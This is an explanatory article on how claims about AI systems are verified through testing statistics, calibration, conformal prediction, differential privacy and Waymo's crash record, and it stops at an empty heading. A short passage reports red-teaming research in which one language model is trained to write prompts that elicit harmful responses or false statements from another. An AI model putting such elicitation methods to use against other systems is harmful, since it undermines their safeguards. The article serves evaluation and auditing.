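# Software mechanisms for verifying claims about AI systems

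## What is a verifiable claim about an AI system?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe them as accurate, fair, secure or reliable, in advertising, contracts and answers to regulators. Software mechanisms for verifying such claims are the tests, mathematical proofs and cryptographic protocols that let others check whether a claim is true. The developer makes the claim and usually holds the system. The auditor, who may be a customer, a regulator or an academic, checks the claim without needing to trust the developer.

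*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. The paper adds that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from what developers publish. No observation could disprove "Our system is robust," for example, because the developer has not said which system, what it is robust to, or how often. The claim needs five additions before an auditor can check it.

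### A loan-scoring model and its data

Suppose a lender uses a machine-learning model to decide on loan applications. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The lender's model takes in an applicant's income, debts, years in their current job and the amount requested, and returns a score. The lender approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off.

The developer derives the scoring rule from past loans instead of writing it by hand. An algorithm adjusts the rule's parameters until the scores fit the known outcomes of these loans, which are called the training set. The developer keeps back some other past loans, the test set, and counts the model's errors on them, because a model can do well on its training set by little more than memorising it.

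The lender cares about next month's applicants, who are in neither set. The system's input distribution describes how likely it is to receive each kind of input, such as an application from a student, a pensioner or someone with two mortgages. A test result applies to new applicants only to the extent that the test set resembles a random draw from that distribution.

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, includes data in the statement of the verification problem. Traditional software verification aims to show M ⊨ P, meaning that a program M satisfies a property P. For a machine-learning model, Wing writes D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for the data, including unseen data. People describing the unseen data tend to make the same assumptions that went into building the model, so Wing suggests checking the description of D separately, for instance with statistical tools.

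### Rewriting "our system is robust"

The lender must first identify the system as version 3.2 of the scoring model, with the cut-off in force on 1 July 2026. The claim should include the cut-off because moving it changes decisions even if the model stays the same.

The next part of the claim is the property. Suppose the lender means that small inaccuracies in an applicant's stated income do not change the decision. The claim then covers a range of alterations and a group of applicants. The range is every whole-dollar income within 2 per cent of the stated figure, with all other entries unchanged, and the group is everyone who applied through the website between January and June 2026.

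A threshold fixes how much failure the claim allows, say 1 per cent of those applicants. Last, an auditor who tests only a sample may be lucky or unlucky in the draw, so the claim needs a level of confidence. At 95 per cent, a system that in truth exceeds the threshold would pass the audit no more than 5 per cent of the time. The claim now runs:

> For at least 99 per cent of the people who applied through the website between January and June 2026, no change of up to 2 per cent in stated income can reverse the decision that version 3.2 of the scoring model gives at the cut-off in force on 1 July 2026 (95 per cent confidence).

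An auditor can check whether changing an applicant's stated income by up to $1,000 would reverse the model's decision. For an applicant who stated $50,000, a computer can run the model on all 2,001 whole-dollar incomes from $49,000 to $51,000. If a share p of applicants have reversible decisions, the chance of finding no such applicants in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.01, that chance falls below 5 per cent once the auditor tests 299 applicants.

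Stricter thresholds need far larger samples. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, meeting a failure-rate threshold of 0.10 with 95 per cent confidence takes 29 trials without a failure, while a threshold of 0.001 takes 2,995. The framework requires the evaluator to set the threshold before the test, based on how much risk is tolerable. A developer who set it afterwards could choose one that the results already met.

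Suppose one of the 299 applicants turns out to have a reversible decision. The data are then compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.6 per cent, which is above the threshold. In the terms of *R-BED*, the claim is "Unresolved", a status separate from both "Supported" and "Refuted". This can happen even when the claim is true. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent satisfies the claim, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Computer scientists call a method sound if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated small probability, and complete if it can establish every true claim of the kind it handles. The 299-applicant test is sound in this sense but far from complete.

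Supporting a claim about every case takes different evidence than contradicting it, as Zhao (2026) shows with a constructed example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm states that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. Zhao rewrites this as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a named policy. Zhao also wants the firm to specify, before anyone reads a record, which records will be used to decide the claim, who writes them, and the rule for deciding. One email shown to violate the policy contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing, but supporting the claim takes evidence that the records captured every email it covers.

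The rewritten claim is also narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it counts a person who approved a whole batch at once. The lender's claim is narrower too, since it now covers income but not debts. Both claims had to be narrowed to be checkable, so anyone who remembers only the original version will believe more than the auditor found.

A precise accuracy figure is not useful if it was measured on the wrong kind of input. Workado, an American company, advertised a tool that it said could distinguish AI-written text from human writing with 98 per cent accuracy. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53 per cent, close to chance. According to the Federal Register's (2025) summary of the complaint, the model could accurately classify only academic writing, while users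 were submitting marketing copy. Workado had therefore specified a property and a threshold but got the input distribution wrong. The FTC's final order forbids the company to make claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time.

### Five claims and four clusters of mechanism

The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, and its 59 authors came from AI companies, universities and research institutes. They sorted the means of supporting claims into institutional mechanisms such as third-party audits, hardware mechanisms such as secure chips, and software mechanisms. As examples of what software mechanisms could support, they listed five claims:

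- The system is robust to natural distribution shift, that is, to ordinary differences between the inputs on which the developer tested it and those it meets in use.
- The system is robust even to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered or designed to make it fail.
- The system has a well-characterised error surface (the way its error rate varies across kinds of input and conditions of use), and users know in which contexts it would be unsafe.
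- The system's decisions show statistical parity, meaning equal rates of favourable decisions, between demographic groups.
- The system gives repeatable or reproducible results.

These are templates. None of them includes a version, a threshold or a level of confidence, so each needs to be made specific, as "our system is robust" was above.

The report describes four clusters of mechanisms, which are at quite different stages of development. One is reproduction, in which outsiders repeat a result, and this is easier when developers publish their code and models. The report uses the term narrowly for getting the same result from the same starting conditions, and more broadly for finding that a reported improvement carries over to other settings. By the time of the report, conferences had begun to award badges for work that others could reproduce.

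Formal verification means mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement. Brundage and colleagues judged the techniques for machine-learning models to be "still in their infancy". Most real models were too large for these techniques, and for many desirable properties nobody had yet written a mathematical statement to prove. The methods worked better on the conventional software around a model. Researchers had run an analysis tool of this kind on YOLO, a widely used image-recognition program, and found memory leaks and unchecked operations that could load wrong but plausible parameters into the network.

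In the third cluster, empirical verification of machine learning by machine learning, one learning system looks for failures in another. In adaptive stress testing, for example, a program learns by trial and error which failure is most likely in a given scenario. Engineers were using it on the next generation of aircraft collision-avoidance software. The paper presents this approach as more practical than proof, but with weaker guarantees. The remaining cluster, practical verification, uses scientific protocols to describe a model's data, assumptions and performance, including whether the training data are representative and how performance differs between parts of the population.

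They were most pessimistic about deliberate attacks. In their view, only one defence, adversarial training (training the model on attacked inputs), had survived several years of attempts to break it. Certificates, which are mathematically derived bounds on a system's behaviour, either covered a limited range of inputs or took too much computing power for all but the smallest real tasks.

Some of this immaturity remains. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable systems. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. In the same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only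 beginning to emerge".

### Three kinds of evidence

Each of these mechanisms produces one of three kinds of evidence, and a developer who has one kind may be tempted to present it as another.

A proof that a claim holds for every input in a set rules out exceptions within that set. The check of 2,001 incomes for one applicant is a small proof of this kind, done by testing every value. This method soon becomes impractical. If ten entries on the form could each take 2,001 values, there would be about 10³³ combinations, and a proof would need a mathematical argument that covers them all at once.

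A statistical estimate describes a distribution and allows exceptions at a stated rate, so its meaning depends on which distribution the evaluator has in mind. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of test questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the fixed set is only a sample of that population. Two language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

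A proof that a stated computation was run shows that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the program. Protected hardware can provide a weaker substitute, a signed statement called an attestation.

The loan model shows how independent the three are. If version 3.2 refuses everybody, no change in stated income can reverse a decision, and one line proves this for every possible applicant. But the model is useless for telling good borrowers from bad. The proof also applies only to the file the auditor examined, and the lender's servers may be running a different one.

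Accuracy and robustness are separate properties, so a good estimate of a model's accuracy does not establish that it is robust. *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018) describes a model that predicted loan grades with high accuracy but misclassified 95 per cent of inputs after small, carefully chosen changes averaging 1.3 per cent per feature. The accuracy figure was still correct for unaltered loan profiles, but an applicant who wants a better interest rate has a reason to alter theirs. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues attacked models built on data from the lending platform Lending Club, changing only the features that applicants themselves can alter. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced robustness and preserved performance on unaltered data, so a developer does not always have to give up one property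 to get the other.

A proof of computation can establish which model a lender used, but not whether anyone should use that model. Suppose a lender proves that version 3.2 of a model gave an applicant a score of 0.31. The proof would be just as valid if the developer had filled the model with random parameters.

The lender's rewritten claim combines two of these kinds, with a proof for each sampled applicant and an estimate across applicants. To also claim that its customers get this treatment, the lender needs evidence that its servers run version 3.2.

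### Choosing the formal definition

Before anyone can prove or estimate a property, somebody has to turn an ordinary word into a mathematical condition, and that condition can be the wrong one even if the mathematics is correct. Wing gives the example of a model that recognises cars in images. On the road, it should recognise a car whether or not the door is dented, but on a factory's quality-control line, it should react to the dent. A proof that dents make no difference would therefore support using the model on the road but show that it is unfit for the factory.

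Brundage and colleagues make the point with privacy. A developer who says that "user data is kept private" may back the claim with differential privacy, a formal standard for publishing results computed from personal data. As Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, set it out, an algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in at most one person's entry and every set S of possible outputs,

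Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or changing one person's data can change the probability of any result only by a limited amount. The limit depends on ε, often called the privacy budget, and δ, a small additional allowance. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, the probability of a result can rise by at most about 10.5 per cent. With ε at 3, it can rise about twentyfold and the algorithm still meets the definition.

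Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about whether a person was in the database. A layperson may well expect a stronger guarantee, that nobody with access to the data can learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. But if a lender publishes differentially private statistics showing that taxi drivers in one town often default, everybody who knows a taxi driver there learns something about that driver, even if the lender never had that driver's records. Vendors can add to the misunderstanding. NIST gives the example of a seller who guarantees that re-identifying a person in the database will be impossible, and it has published guidelines to help buyers assess such claims.

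There is evidence that people misread the term "differential privacy". Cummings and colleagues surveyed 2,424 people, some of whom read typical descriptions of it drawn from companies, the press and academic work. One description said that joining a dataset carried almost no risk. The odds that its readers thought their information was safe from hackers were 2.58 times those of people who had read no description. Whether they were right depends on which form of differential privacy is used, which the descriptions left out. In the local form, each person's device adds random noise before sending anything, so a hacker who breaks into the organisation's database finds only noisy data. In the central form, the organisation collects the true records and adds noise only to what it publishes. A hacker, a court order or a curious employee can expose those records without violating the formal guarantee.

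In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this with explanations laid out like nutrition labels, which list who could and could not access a person's data. In a survey of 698 people, they found that revised versions of the labels were a promising way to set accurate expectations, but that explaining how the technique works was not enough. Their label for the central form of differential privacy has five rows, for hackers, law enforcement, employees, published charts and other organisations. Of these, differential privacy protects only against disclosure through the published charts.

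## How well can testing map where a system fails?

A single accuracy figure averages over every kind of input in a test, while the error surface is how the system's errors vary across those kinds of input. Brundage and colleagues list the claim that a developer knows its system's error surface and has told users where the system would be unsafe.

Suppose two camera systems detect pedestrians for cars, and 5 per cent of the test images show night-time scenes. The first system misses 2 per cent of pedestrians both by day and by night. The second misses 1 per cent by day and 21 per cent by night. Both have an average error rate of 2 per cent, but the second is too dangerous to use at night.

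A slice is a subset of inputs that share a feature, such as night-time images. If a slice makes up a share w of all inputs and the system gets a share e of the slice wrong, the slice adds w × e to the average error rate. An average error rate of A therefore shows only that e is at most A/w. If the average is 2 per cent, the system could fail on 40 per cent of a slice that makes up 5 per cent of inputs, or on all of a slice that makes up 2 per cent.

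### What a run of clean tests proves

The formula behind the lender's 299 applicants, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives an upper limit on the failure rate p after any number n of clean tests. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no failures falls to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

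In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they did no worse.

The formula assumes the tests are independent. A thousand frames from one video of a crossing are closer to one test than to a thousand, because whatever causes an error in the first frame will probably cause errors in the rest.

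### The price of testing every slice

Suppose the developer of the camera system describes each scene by ten yes-or-no attributes, such as night or day, rain or dry, freeway or not, and roadworks or not. These attributes divide all scenes into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 slices. The developer wants to claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent in every slice.

Running 299 clean tests in each slice would not be enough. A slice with a failure rate of just over 1 per cent has nearly a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If all 1,024 slices were that bad, about 51 would pass. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole set of claims, the simplest method divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the slices. Each slice then gets 0.05/1,024, or about 0.005 per cent, and the number of clean tests it needs is

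n = ln(0.05/1,024) / ln(0.99) ≈ 988.

Over 1,024 slices, that comes to 1,011,712 tests. The stricter confidence level adds relatively little, since it only raises the number of tests per slice from 299 to 988. The total is large mainly because there are so many slices. With 20 attributes instead of ten, there would be about a million slices, and the developer would need about 1.8 billion tests.

Collecting the inputs may be harder than running the system on them. If a slice makes up one in 10,000 scenes, a developer would have to sample nearly 10 million scenes of ordinary driving to find 988 examples. Staged or simulated scenes are quicker to get, but the result depends on how well they match real ones.

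A developer needs far fewer test scenes to support a coarser claim that covers each attribute separately. Each scene then counts towards ten slices at once, one per attribute, such as "night" or "day" for one attribute and "rain" or "dry" for another. The table assumes that test scenes are balanced across the attributes.

| Slices the claim covers | Number of slices | Clean tests per slice | Total tests |
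|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time | 20 | 597 | about 1,200 |
| Every pair of attributes | 180 | 815 | about 3,300 |
| Every set of three | 960 | 982 | about 7,900 |
| All ten together | 1,024 | 988 | about 1,012,000 |

The claims that need less testing can be true even when the system has serious failures. Suppose the system always fails on one of the 1,024 full combinations of ten binary attributes. That combination makes up 1/128 of any three-attribute slice that contains it, so the slice's failure rate is only 0.78 per cent, and the claim about every set of three attributes would still be true.

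An auditor who demands no failures will also reject good systems. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent everywhere, ten times lower than claimed, a given slice would have only a 37 per cent chance of passing 988 tests without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing in all 1,024 slices, the system could fail only about once in 10 million inputs. The auditor can avoid this by allowing a few failures per slice, but then needs more tests to reach the same confidence.

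### Finding slices that nobody listed

The ten attributes were a guess about what matters. The camera system might instead fail on a group that isn't on the list, such as people carrying umbrellas. Slice discovery methods look for such groups in the system's errors.

The usual procedure starts with a test set for which the developer knows which outputs were wrong. A neural network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. A clustering algorithm then groups the inputs by their embeddings and errors, favouring groups where errors are common. Next, a person or a language model proposes a description of each group, such as "people holding umbrellas". Finally, the developer collects new inputs that fit the description and measures the error rate on them.

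The last step is needed because a search through many groups will find some that look bad only by chance. If 1,000 groups of 50 inputs each all have a true error rate of 5 per cent, about three of them will contain eight or more errors, an apparent rate of at least 16 per cent. On fresh inputs, the rate in those groups would fall back to about 5 per cent.

The search can miss weak slices too. In a 2022 paper, *Domino*, Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues tested such methods in 1,235 settings where they already knew which slice was weak. Their method found the slice in 36 per cent of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. So a developer whose search finds nothing has learned rather little about whether a weak slice exists.

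### Confidence scores and calibration

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. If the scores were reliable, users would get a warning about each doubtful case and wouldn't need a list of weak slices. A system is calibrated if its scores match its success rate. For example, 80 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

To measure calibration, an evaluator sorts the test answers into bins by score. In each bin b, the evaluator compares the average score, conf(b), with the share of correct answers, acc(b). The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

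ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Suppose a system gives 800 answers with a score of 0.6, and 480 of them are correct. It gives another 200 with a score of 0.9, and 160 of those are correct. Accuracy matches the score in the first group and is 0.1 below it in the second. The second group makes up 0.2 of all answers, so the calibration error is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

Further training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives a calibration error of 0.007 for the base model on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 0.074 after the training that turned it into an assistant.

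Like accuracy, calibration is an average. Suppose half of a lender's customers default at a rate of 8 per cent and the other half at 2 per cent, and the model gives everyone a 5 per cent chance of default. Its calibration error is zero, because 5 per cent of all customers do default. Yet the 5 per cent estimate is wrong for both halves and doesn't help the lender decide who should get a loan. An evaluator can compute the calibration error within each slice, but that again requires enough labelled examples from every slice.

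### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores into a guarantee even when they are badly calibrated. Instead of one answer, the system returns a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a target of 90 per cent, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside 999 labelled inputs that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
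2. Give each one an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
3. Sort the 999 error scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the threshold.
4. For a new input, list every answer whose error score is at or below the threshold.

With n calibration inputs and a permitted miss rate δ, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The method works because the error score of the correct answer for a new input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 999 calibration inputs, the ranking has 1,000 scores, and the correct answer's score has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds whatever the quality of the model, but a poor model produces longer lists, which in the worst case contain every possible answer.

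The argument requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when all are random draws from the same distribution. If the distribution changes after calibration, the guarantee can fail.

The 90 per cent is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. For the 999 inputs the developer drew, the true figure will usually be between about 88 and 92 per cent. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a stricter "two-level" guarantee, in which the target must hold for all but a small fraction of possible calibration sets. A developer who wants at least 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence would use about the 915th score instead of the 900th, which makes the lists slightly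 longer.

Neither version guarantees coverage within a particular slice. If night-time images make up a tenth of the inputs, the prediction sets could contain the right answer for every daytime image and no night-time image, and average coverage would still be 90 per cent. For a slice that makes up a share w of the inputs, average coverage of 1 − δ guarantees coverage of only 1 − δ/w within the slice, and nothing when w is δ or less.

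A guarantee for each individual input would solve this, but Long and colleagues explain that this is generally impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Requiring coverage on arbitrary subsets can make the prediction sets very large. Meaningful guarantees are possible for a limited set of groups that the developer names in advance, most simply by calibrating each group separately. For 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, each group then needs at least 29 calibration inputs, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The developer therefore still has to know which groups matter and collect data for them.

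### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low. The developer picks a cut-off, and the system answers only when its confidence score is above it. The developer can then guarantee the error rate among the answers the system does give.

Suppose the developer fixes the cut-off in advance and tests 1,000 new inputs. The system answers 600 of them, all correctly. By the rule of three, the error rate among its answers is below about 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the developer had instead tried 100 cut-offs on those same inputs and kept the best one, the limit would be nearly 1.3 per cent, since each cut-off was another chance to get an error-free result by luck.

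Tests that count only correct answers give developers no reason to build systems that abstain. In a September 2025 article, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model was still unreliable, since 54 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong.

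Abstention fails in any slice of inputs where the system is confidently wrong, because its confidence score stays high and it keeps answering. Sometimes there is also no safe way to abstain. A chatbot can reply that it does not know, but a car that stops on a freeway because its software is unsure creates a new hazard.

### Searching for likely failures

Most random tests use inputs that the system handles well. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. It runs the system in a simulator while a second program chooses a disturbance at each moment, such as an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian who suddenly speeds up.

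The second program learns by reinforcement, which means it tries many sequences of disturbances and repeats what earns a high reward. At each step the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability under ordinary conditions, so common disturbances reduce the total reward slightly and rare ones reduce it a lot. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the system came close to failing. Because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, the program in effect searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

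If the simulator is accurate, a failure found in this way is strong evidence against a claim that the system never fails. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a better search might have found one. The rule of three does not apply, because the program did not draw its scenarios at random.

Researchers run similar searches on language models. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues trained one language model to write prompts that would draw a chosen behaviour out of another. The prompts produced harmful responses for every item in a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and succeeded 85 per cent of the time when the target behaviour was a false statement. These figures measure how well the search elicits these behaviours, not how often ordinary users would encounter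 them.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A failure that happens once in a million uses will probably not appear in 10,000 random tests, but it will happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses. One way to estimate such rates is importance sampling. The tester makes the dangerous conditions more common, then corrects the estimate to account for the change. Suppose a car's brakes fail whenever there is a burst of sensor noise, and only then, and that a burst occurs on one trip in a million. The tester sets the simulator to produce the burst on one trip in ten, which is 100,000 times too often, so each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. In 1,000 simulated trips there will be about 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate is (100 × 1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million.

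This works well if the tester has chosen the right conditions to make more common. If the brakes also fail under other conditions that the altered simulator rarely produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester will not be able to tell from the results.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's 2025 conference paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular word fragment the model's top choice. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Even at one in 100,000, plain sampling would be more likely than not to find no cases. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A second approach, which fits a simple distribution to the model's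 internal values and extrapolates from it, did worse but still beat plain sampling.

Erik Jones and colleagues worked with full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also from 2025. For each test query, they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that the query makes the model show the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 can look safe to a tester who sends it once. The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample of queries grows predictably as the sample gets larger. They fitted this trend to the riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to the number of queries expected in use. The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

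A forecast of this kind assumes that the trend will continue, that users will send queries like those the testers sampled, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The rule of three doesn't depend on a trend, but it can't show that the failure rate is much lower than one over the number of tests.

### Waymo's record on streets and freeways

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes more about its errors than its competitors do. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 expected of average human drivers in the same cities.

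Waymo also breaks the figure down by type of crash. At junctions, its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, 96 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 404. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48 per cent fewer than the benchmark of 169. Front-to-rear collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The counts include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

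Independent evidence supports the overall result. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and estimated that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The study includes only 64 driverless crashes in total, so the estimate for each city is based on few crashes.

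Waymo's figures rank the cities differently. It reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. The two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. A city can also have a large percentage reduction because its human drivers crash so often, and human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Testers need to define an error precisely before they can say where an error surface is high.

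All of Waymo's comparisons are for surface streets, so the 82 per cent figure is compatible with almost any failure rate on freeways. The company states that it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and too few miles overall to judge fatal crashes. It also combines results from successive versions of its software, because separating them would weaken the statistics.

In the spring of 2026 Waymo's cars began driving into freeway construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 cases, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo restricted its freeway service and recalled the software. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, the software could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, fail to recognise the construction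 zone, or both. The first failure occurs when a construction zone and another hazard are present together, so a developer who tested closures only on otherwise empty freeways might never see it.

The 13 cases are also a good example of tests that are not independent. The Washington Times (2026) reports one entry on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Every car ran similar software, so if one mishandled a closure, the next was likely to do the same. In an estimate of how many closures the system gets wrong, 13 entries on three days may count as only about three observations.

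Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, but the problem returned. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua's Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

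According to Waymo, the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injuries, so it would not have counted as an error in the crash statistics even if those had covered freeways. A regulator who wants to know whether a car will drive towards road workers has to count every time a car enters a closure, including when no harm results.

Potter reports that before freeways reopen, the department wants proof that the system can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. "Reliably" still needs a threshold. If it meant entering fewer than one closure in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence, Waymo would have to show that its cars had encountered about 3,000 separate closures without entering any. Repeated passes by the same closure would not count. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence without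 putting passengers in driverless cars.

### What counts as informing users

Waymo's safety page discloses that its comparison covers only surface streets, so a careful reader of the method will learn that the 82 per cent does not apply to freeways. This reports the evidence honestly but does not warn readers how the car might fail. Before April 2026, Waymo might have been able to say only that it had too few miles to tell, not that the car may drive into a construction zone.

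A developer's notice about where a system is dangerous to use should also list the contexts that have not been tested. If a context has not been tested, the system's failure rate there could be as high as 100 per cent. If the notice lists only the known dangers, users may assume that everything else is safe.

Users must also be able to recognise when they are in a context where the system is unreliable, and respond. A radiologist who knows that a system is unreliable on children's scans can check the patient's age and ignore the output. But a passenger in a driverless taxi does not choose the route and may not see the traffic cones until the car is among them. Road workers face the same risk and, unlike passengers, have not accepted any terms of service.

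In cases like these the developer itself has to act on the warning, as Waymo did when its cars had trouble with flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. NHTSA reports that every affected vehicle had the change by 20 April 2026. Passengers did not need to know about the defect, as long as the limits were right and the cars kept to them.

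When users decide whether to rely on a system, an auditor can check whether they understand its limits. The surveys on differential privacy showed that people can read an accurate description and still form a false belief. An auditor could describe ten situations to a sample of radiologists, including some outside the system's tested range, and ask in which ones they would rely on its output. If many of them would rely on it for a child's scan despite the developer's published warning, the developer has not informed its users.

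## Can a system be shown to work when its data change?

The rule of three, calibration and conformal prediction all describe how a system performs on the distribution its test data came from. A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere, or keeps one for several years, will use it on a different distribution. A developer who claims that the model is robust to natural distribution shift means that its error rate will stay below a threshold despite this difference. How an auditor can check the claim depends on what changes in the data.

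### Three ways for data to change

Let x be an input and y its correct answer, or label. The probability of seeing the two together factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the label. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* discusses what could change when a model trained on data from a Boston hospital to predict whether heart patients will deteriorate is used at another site.

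- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The new site may be a specialist centre whose patients have higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. High readings are more common there, but a patient with a given set of readings faces the same risk as in Boston.
- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. In Boston, patients deteriorated in about 4.4 per cent of five-minute windows. The new site may have a different rate, although patients who deteriorate show the same signs.
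- In concept drift, P(y | x) itself changes. If doctors at the new site intervene earlier, fewer patients with the same readings go on to deteriorate, so the correct prediction for the same input is different.

Label shift can make a model's warnings much less reliable even if its error rates for sick and healthy patients stay the same. Suppose a screening model flags 90 per cent of patients who have a disease and 10 per cent of those who don't. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have the disease, half of the flagged patients are sick. In a clinic where only 1 per cent have it, one in twelve flagged patients is sick.

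In practice, several things usually change at once. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists changes in disease prevalence, new treatment guidelines and new laboratory hardware among the causes of failing predictions. A hospital could go through all three in a year. A developer who says that only the inputs have changed therefore needs separate evidence for that claim.

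### What tests on real shifts have found

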